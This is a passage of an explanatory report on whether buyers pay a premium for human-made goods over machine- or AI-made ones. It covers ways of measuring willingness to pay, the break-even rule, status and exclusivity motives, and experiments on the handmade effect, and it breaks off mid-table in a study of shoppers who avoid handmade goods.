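# The Price Premium for Human-Made Goods and Services, and Whether It Extends to Software

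## What a human-made premium is and how it is measured

The human-made premium is the extra amount a buyer will pay for a good or service because a person, not a machine, made or delivered it. In India, for example, shoppers can buy handwoven fabric or cheaper fabric from a power loom. The two can look much alike, so since 2006 the Indian government has run a certification scheme, the Handloom Mark, to assure buyers that a cloth is handwoven. The mark is useful to sellers only if some shoppers care how cloth is made. By June 2026 the scheme had issued 29,402 registrations, according to the Press Information Bureau's *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026).

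Buyers of stories, pictures, advice and software can now choose between work made by people and work made by AI. If enough buyers will pay enough extra for the human version, people could keep earning a living from work that AI does for less. It is unclear whether buyers will do so, especially for software and other knowledge work, where they often never meet the maker.

The human-made premium is the difference between a person's willingness to pay for a human-made good and for its machine-made equivalent. Willingness to pay is the highest price a person would give for a good. At that price, according to Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, the buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying. Someone who would pay up to $30 for a handwoven scarf and up to $22 for an otherwise identical scarf woven on a power loom has a premium of $8.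 The premium can be zero, or negative if the buyer trusts the machine more.

### Origin preference and quality preference

Shoppers can pay the same $8 for different reasons. One shopper pays it because she thinks handwoven cloth lasts longer. She has a quality preference, which means she chooses human work because she expects it to be better, safer or more reliable. Another shopper would pay the $8 even if the two scarves matched thread for thread, perhaps because he wants the weaver to have the money, or because an object that somebody worked on means more to him. He has an origin preference, which means he values human work for its own sake, even when the quality is the same.

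In food studies, a preference for quality can easily be mistaken for a preference for human-made goods. In four experiments described by Toronto Metropolitan University (2025), US fast-food customers expected a robot's cooking to taste worse and would pay less for the same meal if a robot made it. In another US study, shoppers first rated hand-sliced deli meat as more appealing than factory-sliced meat, according to Food Manufacturing's *Hands Off*. Their interest in the hand-sliced meat fell after they read that meat from the deli counter carries a substantially higher risk of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, though the standard prepackaged meat did not automatically gain appeal, FoodIngredientsFirst reported. So at least part of the preference for hand-slicing depended on a belief about the product, and new information could remove it.

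For this reason, once machines match human quality and buyers know it, only a preference for human origin could sustain a premium. Buyers may take a while to find out, and until then a mistaken belief that the human version is better supports a premium as well as a true one. If the machine's version becomes better, the quality part of the premium turns negative, and the human version sells for more only if the origin part is large enough to outweigh it.

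Researchers can separate the two by varying what buyers know. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market for small computer games, some made by people working with an AI coding agent and others by an AI alone. They told only one group of buyers who had designed each game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uninformed buyers bid 40 cents for human games and 45 cents for AI games, while informed buyers bid 46 and 44 cents. The human games go from 5 cents behind to 2 cents ahead, and this 7-cent change is the effect of knowing the origin. One weakness of the method is that a label may also change the quality buyers expect. Conlon and Schwardmann reduced this problem by having buyers try each game before bidding.

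### Asking people what they would pay

The cheapest way to measure a premium is to ask people what they would pay. A survey can ask an open question ("What is the most you would pay?") or name a price and ask whether the respondent would pay it. In conjoint analysis, respondents choose repeatedly among products that differ in price and other features, and the researcher estimates from their choices how much money each feature is worth to them. Because respondents do not actually pay, all these methods measure stated preferences. Their main advantage is that they work for products that do not exist yet, unlike tests with real purchases.

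People tend to overstate what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies that had measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product, and found that the hypothetical figure was about 21 percent higher on average. The gap varied considerably by product. For everyday convenience goods, their model estimates it at 9 percent with direct questions and 19 percent with conjoint and other indirect methods. For specialty goods, which people search hard for and find difficult to judge, the estimates are 28 percent with direct questions and 40 percent with indirect methods. Most handmade and commissioned goods are probably specialty goods.

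They give two main reasons. People answering a hypothetical question do not have to stay within their budgets, so they can name sums they would not actually pay. And people who are unsure how useful a product would be to them are worse at predicting what they would pay for it. The evidence for the second reason is stronger. Specialty goods showed the larger error in every version of the analysis, while the effect of a product's value, which bears on the budget explanation, was small and only weakly significant.

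A stated premium can be overstated by more than 21 percent, because it is the difference between two stated values. Suppose a buyer would really pay $12 for a handmade mug and $10 for a machine-made one. If she overstates both by 21 percent, her stated premium is $2.42 instead of $2, which is a tolerable error. If she overstates the handmade mug by 21 percent and the other by 10, her stated premium is $3.52, or 76 percent too high. There is some reason to expect buyers to overstate the handmade item more, since they can favor human makers in a survey without having to pay. In an experiment reported in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), over a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even that group bid about the same amount of real money whether the label named a human or an AI as the author.

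### Auctions and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method

An incentivized experiment is one in which participants' choices cost or earn them real money. The usual tool for measuring willingness to pay this way is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which three researchers of those names published in 1964. For a handmade mug it runs like this:

1. The buyer states the highest price she would pay for the mug.
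2. The experimenter draws a price at random, say anywhere between $0 and $20.
3. If the drawn price is at or below her bid, she gets the mug and pays the drawn price, not her bid.
4. If the drawn price is above her bid, she pays nothing and gets no mug.

Her bid determines whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she has no reason to bid more or less than the mug is worth to her. Suppose it is worth $12. If she bids $8 and the draw is $9, she misses a $3 gain. If she bids $16 and the draw is $14, she must pay $14 for a $12 mug. Over all possible draws from $0 to $20, a bid of $12 earns her an average gain of $3.60 (she buys 60 percent of the time, at an average price of $6), while bids of $8 and $16 both earn $3.20. To find a premium, the experimenter compares bids on the human-made and machine-made versions, collected from the same people or from two randomly chosen groups.

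A second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, also gives people a reason to bid what an item is worth to them, because the winner's own bid does not set the price. In *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) registered a trial in which each participant has £12 and makes sealed bids in ten rounds, either on artworks or on mugs printed with a haiku. Depending on the group, the participant is told that a person or an AI made the work. A computer then sorts participants into fours and picks one round for each four. The highest bidder in that round wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. The team explains to participants that the winner's own bid does not set the price and has them practice before the bidding starts.

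These methods remove the main fault of surveys but have faults of their own. A careless bid carries a small penalty. In the mug example, a bid that misses by $1 costs the buyer two and a half cents on average. In theory, the range of possible prices should not affect anyone's bid, and *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) sets out a test of whether it does in practice. The stakes are also often low. Abel and Johnson's participants could bid at most a 50-cent bonus, or six minutes of typing work, to read the end of a story, so the study could not have detected a larger premium. Those bids were also private, and Abel and Johnson note that outside the laboratory people may pay extra for human work partly so that others see them do it.

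Some studies use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method without real payments. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), for example, participants bid up to $15 for the use of a text, but the researchers did not carry out the payments, so the bids count as stated preferences.

### Sales data

Sales records show what people paid with their own money in ordinary shops, where friends and neighbors could see them. But products in shops differ in more than one way. Premium cigars, for example, are handmade, but they also have a whole-leaf wrapper and long-cut filler. Sales figures can't be used to separate how much of the price pays for hand rolling and how much for the tobacco. Premium cigar smokers also have higher incomes than smokers of cigarillos and small filtered cigars. The National Academies' *Premium Cigars* (2022) reports that premium cigars made up no more than about 3 percent of the cigars Americans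 smoked in any year from 2010 to 2020.

A seller can get around this by offering one product under two labels. The showerhead company Afina tried it in 2025 with country of origin, which differs from human origin but poses the same measurement problem. Its website offered a version made in Asia for $129 and one made in the United States for $239. Axios (2025) reported 584 sales of the imported version and none of the American one. More than 25,000 people visited the site during the two-week trial, according to GBH's *What a Texas showerhead salesman discovered about 'Made in the USA' labels* (2025). The result shows that none of the 584 buyers valued American manufacture at more than $110, the gap between the two prices. Many may have valued it at $20 or $50, which a test at one pair of prices cannot detect.

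### The break-even rule

The showerhead buyers were following a rule that holds for human-made goods too. Call the difference in price between the human-made and the automated version the cost gap. A buyer who wants the good compares what is left over after paying for each version:

value of human version − its price > value of machine version − its price

Moving the prices to one side and the values to the other gives

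human-made premium > cost gap

A buyer chooses the human version only if their premium for it, counting both origin and quality, exceeds the cost gap. If buyers value the machine-made mug's better quality at $3, their preference for human origin must be worth more than the cost gap plus $3.

The rule applies to each buyer separately, so an average can mislead. Suppose 100 people each want one mug. A machine-made mug costs $10 and a handmade one $25, a cost gap of $15. Everyone values the machine-made mug at $12, but their premiums for a handmade one vary as follows.

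| Premium for a handmade mug | Buyers | Choice at a $15 gap | Choice if the potter charges $14 (gap $4) | Choice if the machine mug falls to $2 (gap $23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | machine | machine | machine |
| $5 | 30 | machine | handmade | machine |
| $10 | 20 | machine | handmade | machine |
| $20 | 7 | handmade | handmade | machine |
| $40 | 3 | handmade | handmade | handmade |
| Handmade mugs sold | | 10 | 60 | 3 |

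Handmade mugs take only 10 percent of sales, even though 60 of the 100 buyers have a positive premium and the average premium is $6.10, more than half the price of the machine-made mug. A survey could therefore truthfully report that most people would pay extra for a handmade mug, while greatly overstating how many would buy one at its actual price. Handmade mugs take a larger share of the money, about 22 percent, because each costs more. Comparing the average premium with the $15 price gap would understate demand, since a handful of keen buyers still support a small trade. Sales depend on how many buyers have premiums above the gap, and few studies are large enough to measure that share well.

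The last column matters most for automation. Handmade sales fell from ten to three because the machine-made version got cheaper, even though buyers' tastes and the potter's price did not change.

### Existence, size and jobs

Arguments about human-made goods often merge three questions that need different evidence. A well-run experiment with labels can settle whether a premium exists for a given good. Whether the premium exceeds the cost gap also depends on prices and on how premiums vary among buyers. The number of jobs it would support depends on sales volume and the hours of work in each item. If a town of 100,000 mug buyers each bought one mug a year, and a potter could make 2,000 a year, the town would have needed 50 potters before machines made mugs. If handmade mugs kept 10 percent of sales, it would need five.

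It is just as unsafe to infer a premium from the number of jobs. India's last handloom census, in 2019–20, counted about 3.5 million weavers and allied workers. Some of the weavers have work because shoppers will pay more for handwoven cloth, but others have it because a 1985 law bars power looms from making 11 kinds of textile. The Press Information Bureau lists this law alongside a 15 percent subsidy on specified yarns and loans at 6 percent interest.

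## Status and exclusivity: why affluent buyers may pay for human labor

A shopper may pay extra for handwoven cloth because few people can afford it and wearing it shows that he can, even if he cares about neither its quality nor its weaver. This premium depends on what other people own and what they can see, so it can disappear when the cloth becomes cheap, even if the cloth and the weaver stay the same.

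### Conspicuous consumption and positional goods

The American economist Thorstein Veblen gave the classic account of this motive in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), where he called spending that displays wealth "conspicuous consumption." One of his examples is a hand-wrought silver spoon worth ten to twenty dollars, which works no better than a machine-made aluminum spoon worth ten to twenty cents. Veblen expected readers to object that people buy the silver spoon for its beauty. He replied that if the owner learned the spoon was a machine-made imitation, even one that only a trained eye could detect, the owner's enjoyment of it, including its beauty, would immediately fall by 80 or 90 percent or more.

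Veblen guessed that a silver spoon believed to be handmade would lose 80 or 90 percent of its value to its owner if it turned out to be a machine-made imitation. The spoon would look the same, so its looks cannot explain the loss. Veblen's explanation was that handwork is a more wasteful way to make a spoon, and its traces prove that the owner could afford the waste. He thought this was why buyers admired the small irregularities of handmade goods, although machines made more accurate ones. Later experiments also found that people value work less when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists studies in which people rated creative works lower when they believed a machine had made them, in one case even though they said they could not tell the works apart. These studies do not establish that people prefer human work because it costs more.

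In Veblen's account, buyers pay a premium for handmade goods such as spoons because making them by hand costs more, not because they value human labor in itself. The premium would disappear if hand labor became cheap.

Economists call this kind of display signaling, which means doing something visible that reveals a fact other people cannot observe directly, in this case wealth. A good works as a signal only if it is costly or scarce and other people can see it. A $5,000 watch costs someone earning $60,000 a year a month's income, but someone earning $3 million less than a day's. Most people on ordinary incomes won't buy one, so onlookers can reasonably assume the wearer is rich. The watch would reveal nothing about wealth if it cost $50, because almost anyone could buy it, or if the owner kept it in a drawer, because nobody would see it.

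The British economist Fred Hirsch widened the idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He defined a positional good as one that people value partly because others have less of it or cannot have it. Van Gogh's paintings are an extreme case because nobody can make more of them. If everyone's income doubled, the same few people would outbid the rest and only the price would change. Economic growth makes ordinary goods cheaper but cannot increase the supply of positional ones, and Hirsch argued that people in rich societies therefore compete harder and harder for them.

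In 1985, the American economist Robert Frank modeled spending by people who care about their percentile rank in the consumption of visible goods. Each buyer gains by moving up but pushes others down, so people as a group spend too much on these positional goods and too little on everything else. Buyers need not be vain to behave this way. For example, parents who want a place at a good public school may have to match what other parents pay for a house nearby.

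Handmade goods are less strictly positional than Van Gogh paintings, because more people would take up weaving if the price of handwoven cloth rose. But the total number of hours people can sell is much harder to increase.

### Human time as the last scarce good

That limit is the basis of an argument that status-seeking will keep people in work however capable machines become. Its proponents reason as follows.

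1. People care about their rank relative to others. One person can gain rank only if somebody else loses it, so a society cannot grow rich enough to satisfy the desire.
2. Nobody can buy rank directly. Other people confer it on the strength of what they see, so people compete through visible purchases.
3. A purchase marks rank only while others cannot easily match it.
4. Suppose a machine could make any good at no cost, and everyone had one. Anybody could have a pair of the Prada sneakers that now sell for about €870, so wearing them would mark nothing.
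5. Each person would still have only 24 hours in a day.
6. People who wanted to display their rank would therefore turn to goods and services that contain somebody's time. They would have to pay for it, and since the machine already supplies everything else, the payment that workers would want is other people's time. A labor market would survive, probably with money to make the exchanges easier.

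The argument fails if the machine can also copy people, because human hours would then be free too. Its proponents accept this.

The premise that people care about rank has the best support. The psychologists Anderson, Hildreth and Howland reviewed the research in 2015 and concluded that people across cultures pursue status for its own sake and that status affects their wellbeing and health. This does not mean that everyone pursues status through what they buy.

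The claim that human time would be one of the few scarce things left is weaker, because people can create scarcity by agreement. Adler (2023), in *Artificial Authenticity*, asks why buyers pay vast sums for things that others can seemingly have for free. Her examples are the art market and the market in non-fungible tokens, which are unique digital records of ownership, often of an image that anyone can copy. Both markets depend on a strict division between the original and the copy. A token's scarcity comes from the record, which takes almost no human time to produce. Similarly, a machine may be able to copy the logo on the Prada sneakers, but trademark law can still forbid it, which would keep the genuine pair scarce.

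Human labor may also be less scarce than it seems. If machines did most of the work, billions of people would have hours to sell, and buying an hour that almost anyone could afford would not signal status. A celebrated chef's hours would still be scarce, so status spending could enrich a few sought-after people and do little for the rest. The argument's proponents concede that buyers would value some people's time more than others', but they do not say how unequal the result would be.

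The hours of labor behind a purchase must also be visible, because status depends on what other people see. Guests at a party can watch a chef cook, but signs of labor in a finished object are easy to fake. Shirtmakers such as the British company Charles Tyrwhitt offer embroidered initials, a traditional sign of a handmade shirt, on shirts that are not handmade. Once enough people buy this option, initials are no longer evidence that someone sewed the shirt by hand.

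### The desire for what others cannot have

Some buyers may value having something that others want but cannot get, even if no one sees them with it. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) models this desire and tests it in four experiments with real money.

In the model, a good is worth what the buyer would enjoy from it plus a boost that depends on somebody else's unmet desire. Suppose Ana would enjoy an art print enough to pay $5 for it and Ben enough to pay $9. If Ben cannot get one, the print is worth more to Ana than $5:

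Ana's willingness to pay = $5 + α × ($9 − $5)

The number α, which lies between zero and one, measures how strongly she cares about having what others lack. If α is one half, she will pay $7. If Ben has a print too, or wants one less than she does, the boost is zero and she will pay only $5. The extra $2 is an exclusivity premium, the amount a buyer pays because others cannot own the good. When there are many other people, the simplest version of the model counts only the person with the largest unmet desire.

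The model implies that a seller can earn more by turning a customer away. Suppose three buyers would enjoy a good to the value of $4, $4 and $20, and α is 0.75. A seller who knows this and charges each buyer that amount earns $28. If she turns away the buyer who values the good most, each of the others will pay $4 plus three quarters of the $16 gap, or $16, and she earns $32. In practice sellers do not know what each customer would pay, but Imas and Madarász prove that a monopolist without this knowledge still does better by excluding some customers at random, as long as there are enough customers.

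In the simplest test, 118 people from a university pool came to a laboratory in groups of four, six or eight. Each participant earned $15 for an unrelated task and could bid some of it on a custom T-shirt through the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a 12-sided die, and people whose seat number came up lost the chance to bid. Everyone else could still buy a shirt, so the remaining bidders were not competing with one another. The median bid was $5 in these sessions, compared with $2.50 when everyone could bid, and the average bid was $1.69 higher.

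In another experiment, 100 people online stated the most they would pay for a print of a painting by one of the two economists, once if all 100 could buy it and once if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median rose from $4 to $6 with the restriction. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, a 2026 essay on work after automation, describes this as another near doubling, but the increase was 50 percent, and only the T-shirt experiment showed a doubling. Even so, a seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to supply would have earned more from the 60 customers than from the 100.

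### Why exclusion is not display

Imas and Madarász give several reasons to think that participants were not signaling. Participants in both online experiments were anonymous, so they had no audience. Imas and Madarász also point to real diamonds and good fakes. Onlookers cannot tell them apart, so a person interested only in display would buy the fake and spend the savings on something else visible. A buyer who wants what others lack has a reason to insist on the real stone, because hardly anyone has an unmet desire for a fake one.

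They also ran sealed-bid auctions for a single T-shirt with 274 people. One person won each auction and everyone else went without, whether or not the experimenter had excluded anyone from bidding. If people bid to show off their income or for the pleasure of winning, they should have bid at least as much when nobody was excluded. Instead, they bid an average of 78 cents more when the experimenter had excluded some people at random, a large difference given that the average bid across the study was $1.41. In other sessions, the experimenter excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. Bids there were much closer to those in sessions without exclusion, as the model predicts, since nobody excluded wanted the shirt more than the winner did.

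In the largest experiment, 446 people in groups of four each bid online for an art print three times. With each round, the number of other members who had a 50% chance of losing the opportunity to buy it rose, from one to two to three. Among bidders who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average bid rose by 68 cents from $3.67. Bidders who knew that the others wanted it no more than they did hardly changed their bids. If people simply liked rare things, both groups should have bid more.

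These experiments are good evidence that exclusion raises willingness to pay even without an audience. How much it matters for affluent buyers is less clear, because the participants came from a university pool and a website for online workers, they had $10 or $15 to spend, and the goods had no outside price to guide them. Among bidders who knew that the others wanted the print as much or more, only 51 percent raised their bids as the risk of exclusion grew, while 29 percent did not change them and 20 percent lowered them.

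The motive is still a concern with status, but a person can satisfy it in private. In Chicago Booth Review's *The Danger of Resentment and Social Exclusion* (2023), Imas explains that knowing other people are worse off can make you feel good about your own standing. Bursztyn and colleagues (2018) found that when a bank lowered the income required for one of its credit cards, existing customers became more interested in a more expensive and exclusive card. The original card may no longer have impressed anyone, as Bursztyn and colleagues thought, or the customers may have missed having something that others could not get, as Imas and Madarász suggest.

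### Whether exclusivity favors human work

Exclusion raised bids in the experiments even though the T-shirts and prints were not handmade. Imas and Madarász also mention the clothing brand Supreme, which sells fairly ordinary branded clothes in limited quantities at very high markups, and limited-edition sneakers that sell for 800 to 1,000 percent more than similar versions. If factories can make their products exclusive by making fewer of them, a desire for exclusivity gives buyers no particular reason to hire people.

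According to Imas's essay, he and Graelin Mandel had people bid on physical art prints, varying the described level of AI involvement and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent and that of AI-generated work by 21 percent. If ordinary copies of a human-made print and an AI-generated print both sold for $10, the single copies would sell for $14.40 and $12.10. The human-made print would then have a $2.30 premium, even though buyers would pay nothing extra for human work when copies were plentiful.

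Imas's explanation is that people see anything made with AI as reproducible, however many copies the seller says there are. This may be because an AI system can turn out endless close variations on request, while a painter can produce only so many pictures in a lifetime. Printing cannot explain the difference, since a printer can run off more copies of either picture. If the maker's capacity is the reason, the result would connect to the argument about human time, because the limit on the maker's hours would make the work feel rarer.

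This result should be treated with more caution than those of Imas and Madarász. Imas's essay gives neither the number of participants nor the margin of error for the two percentages, so it is hard to tell how reliable the gap between them is. The AI-generated prints also gained 21 percent, so a seller of AI work can still profit from keeping it scarce. Imas extends the finding, by argument alone, to teachers, nurses, therapists and other workers whose presence is part of what the customer pays for. But a patient may value a nurse's attention highly without taking any pleasure in other patients' lack of it.

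### Status through land, rare objects and ownership

Rich people can also compete for status in ways that employ hardly anyone. The economist Philip Trammell makes this objection in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought. He agrees that the rich will at first bid up the prices of scarce things, including human work. But he argues that human work will have to compete for their money with other scarce things, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and patented products.

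People can also win status by owning productive things. Trammell observes that buyers often accept a lower return in order to own a sports team, a racehorse, a media outlet or a famous hotel. He thinks Elon Musk bought Twitter partly in this spirit. In the purest case, people compete over who is richest, entirely by saving and investing.

Trammell expects this way of competing to win out over time, because it adds to a fortune, while hiring people uses one up. Suppose two families each have $100 million and earn a 5 percent annual return. One spends 4 percent of its fortune a year on servants, handmade furniture and private concerts, and the other reinvests everything. The spending family would hold about a third of their combined wealth after 20 years, an eighth after 50 and a fiftieth after 100. In principle, Trammell writes, two people competing over their holdings could drive the share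 of income that goes to owners of capital to 100 percent, once machines can build more machines without human help.

Some of the assets on his list do employ people. A football club needs human players as long as spectators want to watch humans play. But it does not need more players when more billionaires want to own it. If a club sells for $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the extra $4 billion goes to the previous owner.

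Imas notes that the very rich now buy handmade clothes, art by known artists, and food picked and cooked by hand, so today's billionaires have not given up consumption to climb the wealth rankings. He does not say what fraction of their money they spend this way, which matters because a billionaire could eat hand-prepared food at every meal and still reinvest nearly everything.

The experiments on exclusion do not settle the matter either. Imas and Madarász assume, but did not test, that people seek superiority through objects rather than money, so their model does not rule out a contest over wealth. Even if they are right, a private beach is also an object that others want and cannot have. The comparison of prints suggests that human work has an advantage over AI work when buyers want something exclusive, but not that it has any advantage over land.

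A better reply is that human work needs to attract only part of affluent buyers' spending. Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income, and claims only that labor can keep a substantial part. The accumulation Trammell describes would also take time, and the argument assumes that heirs will keep reinvesting. Fortunes often pass to people with other tastes, some of whom will want a household staff. It is therefore reasonable to expect some status spending on human work over the next few decades. But the experiments do not indicate that there will be enough to employ a large part of the population, and Trammell's objection becomes harder to answer over a century or more.

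### When nobody can see the maker

A dinner guest can watch the chef at work and ask the host who painted a picture, but the maker of most things is harder to identify, even on close inspection. In a study described by Columbia Business School, participants generally could not distinguish lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol from AI imitations, even when they were confident they could.

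If buyers pay for human labor to display their status, other people must be able to tell that a person did the work. India's Handloom Mark can assure a shopper that her cloth is handwoven, but the tag won't impress anyone else if she cuts it off before wearing the cloth. By this reasoning, a handmade object that looks machine-made should sell for no more than the machine-made version, except to buyers who expect to talk about it. This is also a weakness in the argument that human time will be the last scarce good, since hours that nobody can see cannot signal status.

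Imas and Madarász's account predicts that a premium can persist even when no one else sees the good. The owner of a handmade watch with a plain case could enjoy it alone, as long as she believes that a person made it and that other people want one and cannot get it. But she has to trust the seller, and she could easily lose that belief if she cannot check the claim and machine-made watches carry the same description. The gap that Imas and Mandel found between human-made and AI-made prints also depends on disclosure. If sellers did not disclose their use of AI, their single copies should gain as much value as human-made ones. If buyers began to suspect AI everywhere, human artists who could not prove their authorship would lose some of their advantage.

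A payroll program meets none of these conditions. The buyer does not show the code to anybody, and thousands of other companies can buy the same program at the same price, so owning it does not set the buyer apart. Even if the seller could prove that people wrote every line, status would give the buyer no reason to pay extra. A program written for only one company could earn an exclusivity premium if other companies wanted it and could not have it, but so could a program that an AI wrote for a single customer. The human-written program would earn a larger premium only if managers thought about code the way Imas and Mandel's bidders thought about art prints.

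## Experiments comparing handmade with machine-made goods

Some people want handmade things even when status plays no part. A person may treasure a hand-thrown mug that no guest ever sees and that the potter will sell to anyone. To find out how common this is, marketing researchers show people the same product with different descriptions of how it was made, so any difference in ratings or bids should come from the description.

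Experiments usually find that people are more attracted to a product described as handmade than to the same product described as machine-made, a result called the handmade effect. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in a research review, *Hand as Offense, Craftsmanship Uniqueness*, that experimenters often count a product as handmade if its maker claims it is, because most modern goods involve both hand and machine work. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a claim, not whether they can detect handwork.

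### Love as a motive

*The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) presented the first systematic set of experiments on the question. Its four studies found that people were more attracted to products described as handmade. According to *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a press release from the American Marketing Association, the products included ceramic mugs, soap, leather goods and stationery, and many participants would pay up to 17 percent more for the handmade items. Since 17 percent is the maximum, the typical premium was presumably smaller.

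Their explanation is that handmade products seem to "contain love." In *Made with Love*, a handWERK interview about the research, Schreier said buyers assume that a craftsman loves his trade, because otherwise he would not have chosen it. They then imagine that this love passes through his hands into the object. Judge, Fernando and colleagues (2020) describe a similar belief as part of a Western folk theory, in which a maker's properties pass into the things he makes. Participants felt this way even when they did not know who the maker was, so a shop might benefit from the effect without identifying the maker.

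Buyers could also like handmade goods for other reasons. Schreier says they expect higher quality and more labor, and think each piece looks a little different. Fuchs and colleagues therefore controlled for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and the maker's pride, and found that love still explained an important part of the effect. If they are right, some of the premium comes from buyers caring that a person made the product.

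The gift experiments, which varied how much love mattered to the purchase, support this account. Participants were more willing to buy handmade than machine-made products as gifts for people they loved, but not for more distant recipients. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they only wanted the best-performing product.

The evidence that people perceive love in the object itself is harder to interpret. Some pictures of handmade goods carried the words "made with love" or heart-shaped graphics, which would have suggested the idea to participants. A later experiment had a different problem, which was how it measured perceived love. *The negative handmade effect* (Song, He and Jiang, 2023) showed 220 Americans an advertisement for a scarf and told some of them that a craftsperson had knitted it by hand. Among participants in an ordinary state of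 mind, the hand-knitted scarf scored 7.08 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.83 for the same scarf without that information. Participants also agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I think this scarf is full of passion," and in the statistical analysis this measure of perceived love accounted for about 1.0 of the 1.25-point difference.

Participants answered the love questions after rating the scarf, which weakens this seemingly strong support for the love explanation. Someone who already likes a scarf may be more willing to call it warm-hearted or full of passion. The analysis therefore cannot show whether the perceived love caused the liking or the liking led people to report love.

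### Goods that express identity

People buy some things partly to express who they are and others mainly to do a job. Consumer researchers call the first symbolic consumption and the second functional consumption. A product can serve either purpose, depending on the occasion. For example, someone may ride a bicycle to work to avoid traffic and ride it at weekends because she thinks of herself as a cyclist.

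Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, tested whether demand for human work is higher when consumption is symbolic. The main article describes four of their six studies. In the simplest, 144 students imagined either getting a tattoo or having one removed. They chose between a person and a modern robot supervised by a person, after the researchers told them that both gave identical results. In two others, participants imagined they were doctors buying a poster of a human skull, either to decorate the office or to explain anatomy to patients. In the fourth, participants imagined they had found eyeglass frames or lenses that suited them perfectly and said whether they preferred them made by humans or robots.

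The table converts the results to a common scale. A score of 0 means participants had no preference on average, and 100 would mean everyone chose the human option as strongly as the questionnaire allowed.

| Human and machine options | Participants | Symbolic use | Score | Functional use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tattooist or doctor, or a supervised robot | 144 | Getting a tattoo | 61 | Removing a tattoo | 21 |
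| Printed poster designed by a person or an algorithm | 322 | Decorating an office | 35 | Teaching patients | 18 |
| Poster drawn by a painter or a drawing robot | 402 | Decorating an office | 39 | Teaching patients | 17 |
| Eyeglass parts made by humans or robots | 201 | Frames | 39 | Lenses | 8 |

In every experiment, participants preferred human work more strongly for the symbolic use. The difference between the two uses was moderate, at about 0.6 standard deviations for tattoos and 0.4 for eyeglasses. The result for printed posters is the most relevant to work done on a computer, because the designer never touched the posters. A person's role in the design was enough to attract buyers, so the preference does not require handwork.

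For functional goods, the preference was weaker but usually present. Participants leaned toward the doctor for removing a tattoo and toward the human artist for teaching patients. For lenses, the score of 8 was too small to distinguish from no preference. Granulo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the preference could reverse where precision matters most. Companies buy most software for the job it does, so the result for lenses is probably a better guide to software than the result for tattoos.

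### Uniqueness as a motive

Granulo and colleagues think that people want symbolic goods to be unique and expect human work to vary more than a robot's. In the experiment with the drawing robot, they measured each participant's general desire for unique possessions with an 11-item questionnaire. The decorative use strengthened the preference for the human painter among the third of participants who scored highest, but made no detectable difference among the lowest-scoring third. The full analysis gave the same pattern, with an estimate of 0.72 and a 95 percent confidence interval that only narrowly excluded zero (0.04 to 1.41).

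The eyeglasses experiment gave more direct support. Participants wanted their frames to be more original and uncommon than their lenses, and those who wanted this had a stronger preference for human production. The desire for uniqueness explained roughly a quarter of the difference in that preference between frames and lenses. Love, quality, the importance of the part and beliefs about how factories normally make it did not explain a significant share.

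This seems to contradict Fuchs and colleagues, who found that love mattered even after they controlled for uniqueness, but the two teams studied different purchases. Gift buyers naturally care about love, while people choosing their own eyeglass frames may care more about standing out. The teams also seem to have measured love differently. Granulo and colleagues asked whether the buyer's frames "should be full of love," which is an unusual thing to want from eyeglasses. Song and colleagues adapted a scale from the 2015 research to measure whether a particular product seems to have love in it. Both love and the wish to stand out could therefore motivate buyers.

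Granulo and colleagues also conclude from the printed posters that people dislike machine design in symbolic goods, but the experiment cannot separate a dislike of machines from a liking for people. When participants wanted decoration, their interest in one drawing fell sharply if an algorithm had designed it, and it did not rise if a person had. Every participant chose between two drawings, one by a person and one by an algorithm, so a low score for the algorithm's drawing was also a high score for the person's. Participants may also have found the skull in the other drawing more decorative.

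How long the premium will last depends in part on why buyers prefer handmade goods. A machine can make every item different, but it cannot love its work in the way buyers imagine. Granulo and colleagues suggest that buyers may accept robots more readily once AI can create unique designs. One result from Song and colleagues is consistent with this. When 401 participants rated a mug, letting them choose its engraving, typeface, colors and packaging raised the machine-made version's score from 6.16 to 7.28 out of nine. The customizable handmade mug scored 7.20, so handwork gave it no advantage. However, those participants had just read an advertisement about people losing control of their lives, a reminder that affects how people see handmade goods.

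### Shoppers who avoid handmade goods

Song and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to study that reminder. They reasoned that a handmade object seems to belong partly to its maker, and that people who feel powerless want things that are fully their own. In one experiment, 209 Americans first wrote about either an ordinary day or a recent event they could not control. Those who wrote about an ordinary day rated a handcrafted coffee mug 6.15 out of nine and a regular one 5.21. Those who recalled a lack of control rated the regular mug higher, at 5.23 compared with 4.31 for the handcrafted one.

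In a second experiment, 218 students at a university in Hong Kong read an article about either birds' habits or how little control people have over their lives. They could then bid real money, up to HK$20 (about US$2.56), for a woolen coaster. The researchers told half of the students that Chinese artisans had knitted the coaster by hand.

| Article read before bidding | Average bid, hand-knitted coaster | Average bid, coaster with no description of its making |
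|---|---|---|
| Birds' habits | HK$7.98 | HK$5.04 |
| Lack of personal control | HK$4.44 | HK$6.73 |

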